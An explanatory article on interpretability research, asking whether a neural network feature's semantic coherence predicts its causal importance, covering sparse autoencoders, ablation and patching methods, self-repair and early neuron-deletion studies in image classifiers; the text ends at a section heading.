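# Does a feature's semantic coherence predict its causal importance to a model's behaviour?

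## What semantic coherence and causal importance mean and how they are measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts, describing what each one responds to or causes, and working out how they combine to produce an output. Modern networks have too many parts to study them all, so researchers mostly study the ones they can describe in words. For example, they label a part that becomes active almost only on Arabic text, but usually not one that becomes active on texts with nothing obvious in common.

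A part of a network is semantically coherent if the inputs that activate it, or the outputs it promotes, share something a person can name. It is causally important to the extent that changing it changes what the network does. Neither definition implies the other, so whether the two properties go together is an empirical question. The answer matters in practice because an explanation built from describable parts covers only as much of the behaviour as those parts produce.

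### Neurons, the residual stream and superposition

Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running vector at each token position the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at a single position. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one number, called a logit,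 for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A neuron is one hidden value in a network's own layers, usually an MLP layer in a transformer. Neurons are an obvious place to start looking for meaningful parts. The coordinates of the residual stream are a worse place because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream together with every matrix that interacts with it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A "unit" is any single part under study, whether a neuron or a learned feature (discussed below).

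Many neurons are hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether a subtle shared property explained these responses and found that it did not; the neuron responds to whiskers and to shiny bonnets. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

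The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network gives each property its own combination of neurons and so represents more properties than it has neurons. This works when the properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Korean text and HTTP requests seldom occur at the same token, so one neuron can help represent both with little risk of confusion.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive inputs, A to D, each followed by its own token. The model's loss, which training minimises, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to split its probability among three tokens for the other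 inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower loss, even though no property is spread over several neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores properties as combinations of neurons, then the units worth describing are those combinations, which are directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder takes the model's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes one activation for each feature $i$:

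$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positively active. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that are on:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the $\mathbf{b}$ terms are fixed biases. Training reduces both the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and a penalty on the total activation of the features. The penalty keeps most features inactive on any given input. A feature is one learned direction together with its activation, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. A dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features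 on a layer of 512 neurons.

The training objective has no term for meaning or for the model's output, so researchers have to check after training whether the features are describable and whether they matter to the model's behaviour.

The rebuilt vector is never quite the original. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper on tracing behaviour through SAE features, keeps the difference in view by writing the activation as an exact identity. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) the equation is

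$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$, the reconstruction error, is whatever the features and the bias miss. The error is a vector like any other, later layers receive it along with everything else, and it carries no description.

One common way of pricing the error appears in a benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*. They replace the model's activation with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, let the model run on, and compute

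$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

with $H^*$ the loss after the replacement, $H_{\text{orig}}$ the model's normal loss, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means the rewriting costs nothing. A score of 0 means it is no better than deleting the layer's activation outright.

Reconstruction error is one part of what remains unexplained. The rest includes units that nobody can describe, the weak activations of units whose strong activations are easy to describe, and components outside a circuit. A circuit is a subset of units and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour.

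### Measuring coherence

The oldest measure of semantic coherence, class selectivity, comes from work on image classifiers. It measures how much more strongly a neuron responds to one class of image than to the others. It requires labelled classes, which ordinary text lacks, so work on language models uses other methods.

The most direct way to measure semantic coherence is to ask people. Bricken and colleagues had a rater score neurons and features without knowing which was which. The rubric covered the rater's confidence in an explanation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the unit's activations and the tokens the unit promotes. The examples came from eleven evenly spaced bands between zero and the unit's maximum activation, because many polysemantic neurons look coherent if you see only their strongest examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language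 Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler scale, on which raters marked how well a description fitted a text from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation).

People are slow, and dictionaries run to millions of features. The usual substitute is an automated procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced for neurons and that others have since adapted for SAE features. It has a describe step and a predict step, and runs like this:

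1. Run the model under study over a large body of text and record how active the unit is at each token.
2. Show a second language model, the explainer, a selection of excerpts with the activations marked, and have it write a short description of what they share.
3. Give the description to a scoring model, along with new excerpts whose activations are hidden, and have it predict where the unit is active.
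4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

The last step produces the unit's interpretability score, which is calculated differently in different methods. In simulation scoring, the original method, the scoring model predicts the unit's activation strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. Paulo and colleagues added variants that need less compute. In detection, the scoring model predicts only whether a whole excerpt activates the unit. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate the unit. A description that names the right tokens but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

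A description's score depends on which excerpts are used to test it. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that Bills and colleagues wrote each description from a neuron's top 20 excerpts out of 50,000, and reported one set of scores on a mixture of top and random excerpts. Such a score mostly measures whether the description separates strong activity from none. It can miss how well the description fits weaker activity. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script in detail and found that 98% of the tokens are Arabic where its activation is above 5, but 25% are where it is barely active, so "Arabic script" is a poor description of the feature's weak activity.

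Everything so far concerns what activates a unit. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the company's summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, acknowledges that this may not explain the unit's effect. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might increment a count of sentences. The description "active on full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases.

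Researchers can see which tokens a feature promotes by multiplying its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, usually after applying the model's final normalisation. The result shows how much the feature raises or lowers the logit of each token in the vocabulary. If the most promoted tokens are "cold", "frozen", "freezing" and "refrigerated", the output has an obvious theme. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, test for such a theme with three criteria: the top ten tokens should have similar spellings, the model's own vectors for those tokens should lie close together, and the logit effects should be concentrated on a few tokens. The method needs no text or second language model, but it captures only the direct path from the feature to the output, and a feature early in a network may act mainly by changing what later layers do.

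Input coherence is the extent to which the texts or images that activate a unit share one describable property, and output coherence is the extent to which the tokens or behaviour it promotes do. A unit can have one without the other. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 32 of Google's Gemma 2 9B model that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. The feature activates wherever a word about reputation is likely to come next, and it is hard to say what those contexts have in common. A procedure that scores only input coherence would classify this feature as uninterpretable.

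### Measuring importance

Measuring causal importance requires an intervention. The basic one is ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with some other value and running the rest of the model to see what changes. Setting an SAE feature's activation to zero subtracts $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from the model's activation vector, with the reconstruction error left in place.

Instead of zero, mean ablation substitutes the unit's average over a dataset, and resample ablation substitutes the unit's value on some other input. The results can differ a great deal. If a neuron outputs 5 on every input and later layers depend on that value, zero ablation may badly damage the model's performance, while mean and resample ablation change nothing because they replace 5 with 5. Zero ablation measures whether the model needs the neuron's output at all, whereas the other two measure whether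 it uses the variation in that output, which is closer to what most people mean by information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that affect the outcome and that papers often leave implicit.

Activation patching makes the replacement more specific by using a value saved from a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one unit with its saved value, and checks whether the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". This measures the unit's importance to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English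 and about a landmark's location, so patching a unit that tracks only those facts has no effect.

The direction of activation patching also matters. Copying a value from the altered prompt into the normal one tests whether the unit is necessary for the behaviour. Copying from the normal prompt into the altered one tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore it. If a behaviour needs both unit A and unit B, corrupting either one breaks it, so both look important in the first test. Restoring only one of them doesn't bring the behaviour back, so neither looks important in the second test.

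Each patch needs its own run of the model, so the computation required grows with the number of units and prompts. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes the standard shortcut, attribution patching, which uses gradients from a single backward pass to estimate the effect of patching each unit. These estimates can have large errors.

In steering, the experimenter amplifies a unit, or adds its direction to the model's activations, and checks whether the output moves towards some concept. With the Arabic-script feature, Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers 1 to 10, held the feature at its highest observed value, and sampled what came next. Steering shows what a unit can cause, while ablation shows what it contributes in normal operation. Steering may use strengths that never occur in normal operation, so its scores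 generally have to weigh the concept's presence against the quality of the text.

Then there is the question of what to read off at the other end. The common readouts are these:

- Accuracy is the share of answers the model gets right. It is easy to understand but coarse, since a unit can weaken an answer considerably without tipping it over into a wrong one.
- Loss needs no special task and can run over any text. Researchers report the rise in loss after an ablation.
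- Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, "Rome" minus "Paris". It picks up partial effects and ignores anything that raises both answers equally.
- KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved, in whatever direction. It catches effects that a single-answer readout would miss, along with plenty that may be of no interest.

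Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference for exploratory work, partly because probabilities can distort the size of an effect. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Even with the replacement and the readout fixed, "how important is this unit?" still has several answers, because it depends on which inputs and which outputs count. Write $\Delta_i(x)$ for the change in the readout when ablating unit $i$ on input $x$. Average importance is the mean of $\Delta_i(x)$ over all data, including the inputs on which the unit is inactive. Importance when active is the mean over only those inputs where it is active. For zero ablation of a feature, which has no effect where the feature is off, the two are linked by a simple product:

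$$\text{average importance} = \Pr(\text{active}) \times \text{importance when active}$$

Some made-up numbers show how far apart they can be. A feature that is active on one text in a thousand, and whose removal raises the loss there by 0.5, has an average importance of 0.0005. A feature that is active on every second text and raises the loss by 0.01 has an average importance of 0.005. The rare feature matters fifty times more when it is active and ten times less on average. (The product fails for mean ablation, which inserts the average even where the feature was off. And many neurons are hardly ever at exactly zero, so for them "active" requires a threshold.)

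Frequency confounds comparisons for the same reason. If describable features are active more or less often than others, a raw difference in average importance may reflect only the difference in frequency. To control for this, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ablates a chosen set of features and compares the damage with that from random sets of equal size, matched for how often and how strongly their features are active.

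Targeted effect is a narrower measure. It is the effect of ablating a unit on the class, token or concept the unit is named after. For the Arabic-script feature, it is the change in the probability of Arabic tokens, not in the loss on text in general. Some versions also adjust for the ablation's side effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the drop in a feature's own target by the average change in everything else, so a ratio near 1 means the ablation caused only general disruption. Karvonen and colleagues use classifiers trained on a model's activations and subtract the average change in accuracy on other classes from the change on the intended one.

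A unit can have a large targeted effect but negligible average importance. For example, a feature for Hebrew script may be the main contributor to a model's ability to handle Hebrew, yet have no noticeable effect on its loss on ordinary web text.

### Which kind of coherence, and which kind of importance

Whether coherence predicts importance is therefore several questions, and their answers can differ. Some studies start with coherent units and measure the effect of removing them. Others start with the units that drive a behaviour and test whether anyone can describe them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets out a third design, which tests a description both as a claim about which inputs activate the neuron and as a claim that the neuron causally carries the concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compare each feature's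 link to its input tokens with its power to promote output tokens, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares interpretability scores with success at steering.

These are the main pairings that researchers have tested:

| Measure of coherence | Measure of importance | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity of a neuron | Loss of accuracy after deleting the neuron, on all classes or on its preferred one | Work on image classifiers |
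| Coherence of the tokens in a feature's weights | Change in the logit of the feature's own top token, on the prompt that activates it most | Liu and Deng |
| Accuracy of a written description of a neuron's inputs | Whether intervening on the neuron changes the model's handling of the described concept | *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* |
| Match between the tokens that activate a feature and those in its output weights | Rise in the probability of the output-weight tokens when the feature is amplified | Arad and colleagues |
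| Interpretability score | Success at steering | *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* |
| Human judgement of the features in a circuit | Estimated effect on the task, used to select the features in the first place | *Sparse Feature Circuits* |
| None: the reconstruction error has no description | Rise in loss when the SAE's rewriting replaces the activation | Karvonen and colleagues |

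## Why coherence and importance might go together or come apart

The effect of removing a feature depends on how active the feature was and on how sensitive the rest of the network is to its direction. Most feature descriptions cover only activity, because researchers write them by looking at the text that activates the feature. Whether coherent features tend to be important therefore depends on how activity and sensitivity are related, and there are plausible arguments both ways.

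### Estimating the effect of an ablation

Write $z_j$ for feature $j$'s activation on some input, $\mathbf{d}_j$ for its direction and $m$ for the readout, such as the loss. Zero ablation subtracts $z_j\mathbf{d}_j$ from the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. The gradient $\nabla m$ lists how fast the readout changes with each coordinate of $\mathbf{x}$, so for a small enough change

$$m(\mathbf{x} - z_j\mathbf{d}_j) - m(\mathbf{x}) \approx -z_j\,(\nabla m \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$$

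This is the attribution patching estimate for zero ablation. One backward pass gives $\nabla m$, and each feature in the dictionary then costs only one dot product. Call the term in brackets the sensitivity, $s_j$. Averaged over data, the estimate splits into a product of means and a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}[-z_j s_j] = -\,\mathbb{E}[z_j]\,\mathbb{E}[s_j] \;-\; \mathrm{cov}(z_j, s_j)$$

The covariance term is needed because the model may be more sensitive to a feature on the inputs where the feature is active. Suppose a feature has activation 1 on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the loss's sensitivity to it is −1 on those tokens and 0 on all others. Removing the feature then raises the average loss by $p$, of which the product of means accounts for $p^2$ and the covariance for $p - p^2$. The two are equal at $p = 1/2$, but at $p = 1/10{,}000$ the covariance is 9,999 times larger, so multiplying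 the feature's average activation by the model's average sensitivity would miss almost the whole effect.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give the general rule in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* At a single token position, the ratio of the covariance to the product of means equals the correlation between $z_j$ and $s_j$ multiplied by the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of each. For an on-off feature, the coefficient of variation of $z_j$ is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 for a feature active half the time and about 100 for one active on one token in 10,000. For the rarer feature, even a weak correlation can therefore make the covariance large relative to the product of means. Guo and colleagues measured the covariance and the product of means for features that a discovery method had selected. The covariance was larger for 52% of estimates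 in GPT-2, 34% and 39% in two Gemma 2 models, and 17% in Llama 3.1 8B, although the GPT-2 and Llama figures rest on only 46 and 23 estimates.

Attribution patching multiplies activation by sensitivity on each input before averaging, so it includes the covariance between the two. Its errors come from treating the network as linear between the normal activation and the ablated one. In the same experiments, the estimate had the same sign as the real effect for 91–97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect. It was less reliable for the size of the effect. Its correlation with the real effects was above 0.9 in GPT-2 and Llama but only about 0.6 in the Gemma models.

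Attribution patching can greatly underestimate a feature's importance when the model's output is saturated. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and one feature supplies the right token's entire lead of 6 logits. The right token has a probability of 99.75%, where the softmax curve is nearly flat. The gradient therefore predicts that removing the feature will lower that probability by 1.5 percentage points, but removing it actually lowers it by almost 50. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes. In this example, the ordinary second-order term would raise the estimate to only about 6 points. Researchers who rank features by attribution patching should therefore check the top of the list, and a sample from the bottom, with real ablations.

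### A rare feature and a common one

Average importance and importance when active can rank a coherent feature and an incoherent one in opposite orders. Suppose that feature A, a coherent feature for Hebrew script, is active on one token in 10,000, and that removing it raises the loss there by 0.5 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Feature B is active on half of all tokens, across unrelated texts, and removing it raises the loss on each by 0.001 nats. Where the features are active, removing A multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 0.61, a large drop, whereas the effect of removing B is barely detectable. Averaged over all tokens, however, removing B raises the loss by 0.0005 nats, ten times as much as removing A.

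B therefore has ten times A's average importance (0.0005 nats against 0.00005), while A has 500 times B's importance when active. Ranking the features by average importance puts B, the incoherent feature, first, and ranking them by importance on active tokens puts A first. Both rankings are correct for what they measure. Average importance is the right measure of how much of the model's overall performance a feature accounts for, while importance when active is the better guide to whether an explanation of one output can leave the feature out.

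Rare features are also harder to measure. A sample of 100,000 tokens contains about ten on which A is active and 50,000 on which B is, so a few unusual sentences could change A's result substantially. A dictionary may also hold thousands of features like A. If their effects were additive, a thousand of them would have a combined average effect of 0.05 nats, a hundred times that of B.

### The case for a link

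Coherence and importance might go together because of how models are trained. Training adjusts the later layers to lower the loss, so they come to use directions that carry useful information. Languages, topics and grammatical roles help to predict text, and people also have words for them. A feature that tracks one of these would then be describable and important for the same reason.

Each step of the argument has a gap. The features that help predict text only partly overlap with the concepts people have words for. An SAE is also trained to reconstruct activations, not to find directions that later layers use. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) says the sparsity penalty makes features "justify their magnitude by contributing to reconstruction". An SAE can therefore learn a feature for a direction that varies a lot but that no later layer uses, and that feature may have a very clear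 description.

Later layers may also cancel what earlier layers added. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to add a vector partly opposed to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated). They then approximated each layer as a linear map to see how it treated the strongest components of the previous layer's output. The layer almost completely cancelled some of these components and amplified most of the others by about half. A feature that an SAE finds between two layers could therefore be gone after the next layer.

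However, this evidence might support a link for another reason. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that a layer activates several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might activate features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer, with more context, might keep only "million". If they are right, a removed feature looks less coherent, because it was active on text that doesn't fit its description, and is also less important, because it has little lasting effect.

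Another argument for a link between coherence and importance is that many incoherent features are not real parts of the model's computation. Under superposition, feature directions overlap, so text that strongly activates one feature can weakly activate others. An SAE may also learn features that reflect quirks of its training data. Features that mostly reflect overlap or such quirks should be hard to describe clearly and have little effect on the model's behaviour.

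That is plausible, but weak activation isn't good evidence of noise. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives what an idealised SAE recovers and finds that it shrinks exactly the features that share dimensions with others. In one example, two such features with true values of 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.2 and 0, while a feature with its own dimension keeps its full value. Ablating the first feature would remove only a fifth of its real contribution, so an important feature would look both weak and unimportant.

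Fitting artefacts can also distort the importance ranking. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed one dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. With features ranked by resample ablation, the reproducibility of the top 50 in GPT-2 rose from 4% to 77.5%. Most of the original top features had apparently ranked highly because of how the SAE handled that direction.

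The noise argument can be tested. If incoherent features are only noise, removing one should do no more damage than subtracting a random vector of the same length on the same inputs.

### The case against

The most general argument against a link is that a description of what activates a feature captures a correlation, which doesn't establish that the feature affects the output. In a minimal example from Guo and colleagues, two features are always active together and equally strongly, but the later layers use only the second. The first feature predicts the output perfectly, yet ablating it has no effect. They also prove that if activations on natural inputs never vary along some direction, no amount of data about activations and outputs on those inputs can determine what a change in that direction would do. In their experiments, the model's sensitivity to a feature was typically 3–5% of what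 the correlation between the feature and the output implied.

This argument shows that a coherent feature can be unimportant, but not that coherent features usually are. When a model predicts text, its outputs tend to resemble its inputs. For example, Arabic tokens mostly follow other Arabic tokens, so a feature that detects Arabic can also usefully promote Arabic tokens. The argument is also weaker against output coherence, because researchers judge that by the feature's effect on the logits.

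Another argument is that some components may do jobs that correspond to no concept, as appears to be the case for several that researchers have studied closely. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found late MLP layers that push down whichever token is currently the most likely. They point out that such layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because they respond to the model's own intermediate results. These layers lack input coherence, but "pushes down the leading token" still describes their function briefly and accurately. A better vocabulary for functions would make some apparently incoherent parts describable.

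Redundancy is a third reason coherence might not predict measured importance. If two features carry the same information, removing only one may not change the model's behaviour. The amount of redundancy differs between families of SAEs, but it affects both coherent and incoherent features. It would completely hide a link between coherence and importance only if it erased nearly all differences in measured importance, and it would reverse the link only if coherent features had many more duplicates than incoherent ones.

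### Self-repair

Redundancy is especially awkward when other components change their output in response to an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual-recall prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer with everything else held fixed, and its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the outputs of later layers change. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also break later computations that depend on the missing layer.

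Two effects explained the difference. After one attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more to the answer. The late MLP layers that reduce the leading token's logit also reduced it less, because it was already lower. Both effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the model's final normalisation also contributes to self-repair. Normalisation divides the residual stream by its length. Suppose the stream is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4, which gives it a length of 5. After normalisation, the longer vector has length 4/5. If an ablation removes the shorter vector, the stream's length falls to 4 and the remaining vector's normalised length rises to 1, an increase of 25% with no change in any other component.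 If the remaining vector also moves the output towards the right answer, this increase offsets part of the damage. Rushing and Nanda also found neurons in late MLP layers that oppose the effect of an earlier attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer), and do so less when an ablation removes that head.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether "repair" is the right word. It argues that a compensating neuron opposes the upstream component all the time, and that deleting the component merely stops this opposition. The distinction affects how accurately an ablation measures a component's contribution. Suppose a component adds 5 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron always subtracts 3 in response. Deleting the component lowers the logit by 2, which is the component's true net contribution. Now suppose the later neuron is a true backup, which adds 3 only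 when the component is missing. Deleting the component again lowers the logit by 2, but the component was contributing all 5 in normal operation, so the ablation measures less than half of its contribution.

McGrath and colleagues conclude that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, ablation tends to understate the importance of the most important components, and a real link between coherence and importance will look weaker than it is. How far this applies to individual SAE features is uncertain, because they ablated whole layers and left open whether the same thing happens to features.

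### Effects that do not add up

A circuit or an explanation combines many features, so it matters whether their separate effects predict their joint effect. For example, a model might give the right answer if at least one of two features is present. Ablating either feature alone then has no effect, so the separate effects sum to zero, but ablating both removes the behaviour.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how common such interactions are. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed 384 random subsets of them, and recorded the model's response to each removal. They fitted a first-order model, which adds up one effect per feature, to 256 of these responses and tested it on the other 128. They then tried a pairwise model, with an extra term for every pair of features.

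| Setting | First-order model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing features, correlation between predicted and real rankings of subsets | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Steering with 16 features, same correlation | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Steering with 16 features, share of variance unexplained | 64% | 39% |

In the later layers, summing the effects of removing features separately gave a good prediction of the effect of removing them together. Across three models and six behaviours, the median share of variance left unexplained was between 1.5% and 8% in these layers, and roughly 11% to 32% in early layers, where more computation follows. The sums were also more accurate for SAE features than for random rotations of the same directions, so the dictionary seems to divide the activation in a way that suits the later computation. Steering was much less additive. One likely reason is that steering adds directions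 at many layers at once, instead of removing parts of an activation the model produced itself.

Ma and colleagues estimated each feature's effect across random subsets in which about half of the other features were missing. In the two-feature example above, this gives each feature an effect of 0.5, because each one restores the behaviour whenever the other is absent. The standard method, which ablates one feature and leaves the rest in place, gives zero for both. A first-order model can therefore fit well even when single ablations badly underestimate importance.

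Guo and colleagues found a case in practice where the estimated effects of single features did not add up to the effect of ablating them together. They ablated two sets of ten features on the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is". For both sets, the sum of the gradient estimates predicted that the probability of "Italian" would rise, but it fell. The estimates were close to the real effects for the two features that they also ablated individually.

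### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The estimate $-z_j s_j$ shows how a comparison between coherent and incoherent features can go wrong. The coherent ones might be active more often, have larger activations, or occur on inputs where any disturbance does more harm. A researcher who wants to isolate coherence needs four controls:

- The two groups should be active equally often. Otherwise average importance may reflect only frequency, as with features A and B.
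- The ablation should remove vectors of the same length, $z_j\lVert\mathbf{d}_j\rVert$, because a longer vector usually does more damage whatever it represents. Length alone doesn't settle the matter. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Guo and colleagues ablated one feature that moved the probability of "Turkish" from 34.9% to 35.3%, and another, with a vector a quarter as long, that moved it to 40.3%.
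- Both ablations should take place on the same inputs, ideally on tokens where both features are active. The replacement value matters here too. Resampling a feature's activation at every token switches it on in places where it was off, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also tests a version that changes the feature only where it is already active.
- The readout should favour neither group. A coherent feature has an obvious target, such as the probability of Arabic tokens, and an incoherent one does not. The loss or the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary treats them alike.

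If coherent features matter more because they are active more often, then matching features on activation frequency removes a real part of the link between coherence and importance. A matched comparison tests whether coherence predicts importance among otherwise similar features, while an unmatched comparison measures how much of the model's behaviour the describable features produce.

Because of backups and interactions, it also helps to ablate features singly and in groups of increasing size, and to repeat the test on more than one dictionary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) points out that one SAE's feature may be split over several features in another SAE that differs only in its random starting point. The study therefore compares each feature with its closest match in the second SAE and with combinations of up to eight features. If a feature splits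 into four equal parts, each part will have about a quarter of the original's importance, even though the model hasn't changed.

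## Deleting selective neurons in image classifiers

The first direct tests of a link between coherence and importance used image classifiers. Researchers measured each neuron's class selectivity, then deleted the neuron to see how much the network's classification accuracy fell.

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. The filter's outputs form a grid called a feature map, and these studies treat the whole map as one neuron.

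### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience. They took each neuron's mean activation on each class of test images and computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the mean for the class that activates the neuron most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over all other classes. Suppose one neuron has a mean activation of 1.9 on waterfalls and 0.1 on everything else. Its selectivity is 1.8/2.0, or 0.9. A second neuron, with means of 1.1 and 0.9, has a selectivity of 0.2/2.0, or 0.1. A neuron that is active on only one class scores 1, and a neuron that is equally active on all of them scores 0.

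The index ignores how active a neuron is overall. A neuron with mean activations of 0.019 and 0.001 also scores 0.9, although deleting it would probably change very little. The index also misses any coherence that doesn't follow class boundaries. A detector of horizontal edges is easy to describe, but it would score close to 0 because every class of image contains horizontal edges.

### Damage to overall performance

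Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a small one with two hidden layers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They deleted one neuron at a time by fixing its activation at zero, and recorded the rise in loss on test images. They chose zero because fixing neurons at their mean did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks. Zero probably disturbs later layers less because these neurons are often at zero in normal operation.

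A neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to how much deleting it harmed the network. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, and many of the highly selective neurons had almost no effect when deleted. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting the more selective neurons tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, selective neurons were no more important than unselective ones.

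Depth explains part of the negative correlation. Selectivity rises with depth, and deletions in early layers do more damage, so pooling all layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Morcos and colleagues therefore looked at each layer separately. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none, positive or negative. They got similar results with mutual information, which can also be high for neurons that carry information about several classes.

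In the same paper, Morcos and colleagues compared networks that memorise with networks that generalise. To force memorisation, they shuffled some of the training labels, which left the network no rule to learn for those images. As they deleted more neurons in random order, accuracy on the training images fell faster in the memorising networks than in networks trained on correct labels. They also trained 200 networks with the same design on the same CIFAR-10 data, without shuffling the labels, and the five that generalised best withstood deletions better than the five that generalised worst.

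Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, made networks more robust to having neurons deleted and made their neurons less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons might harm performance, and that methods which focus on them may be misleading. The evidence for harm is indirect, because batch normalisation changes many things about a network and the comparison can't show that lower selectivity caused the greater robustness.

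### Damage to individual classes

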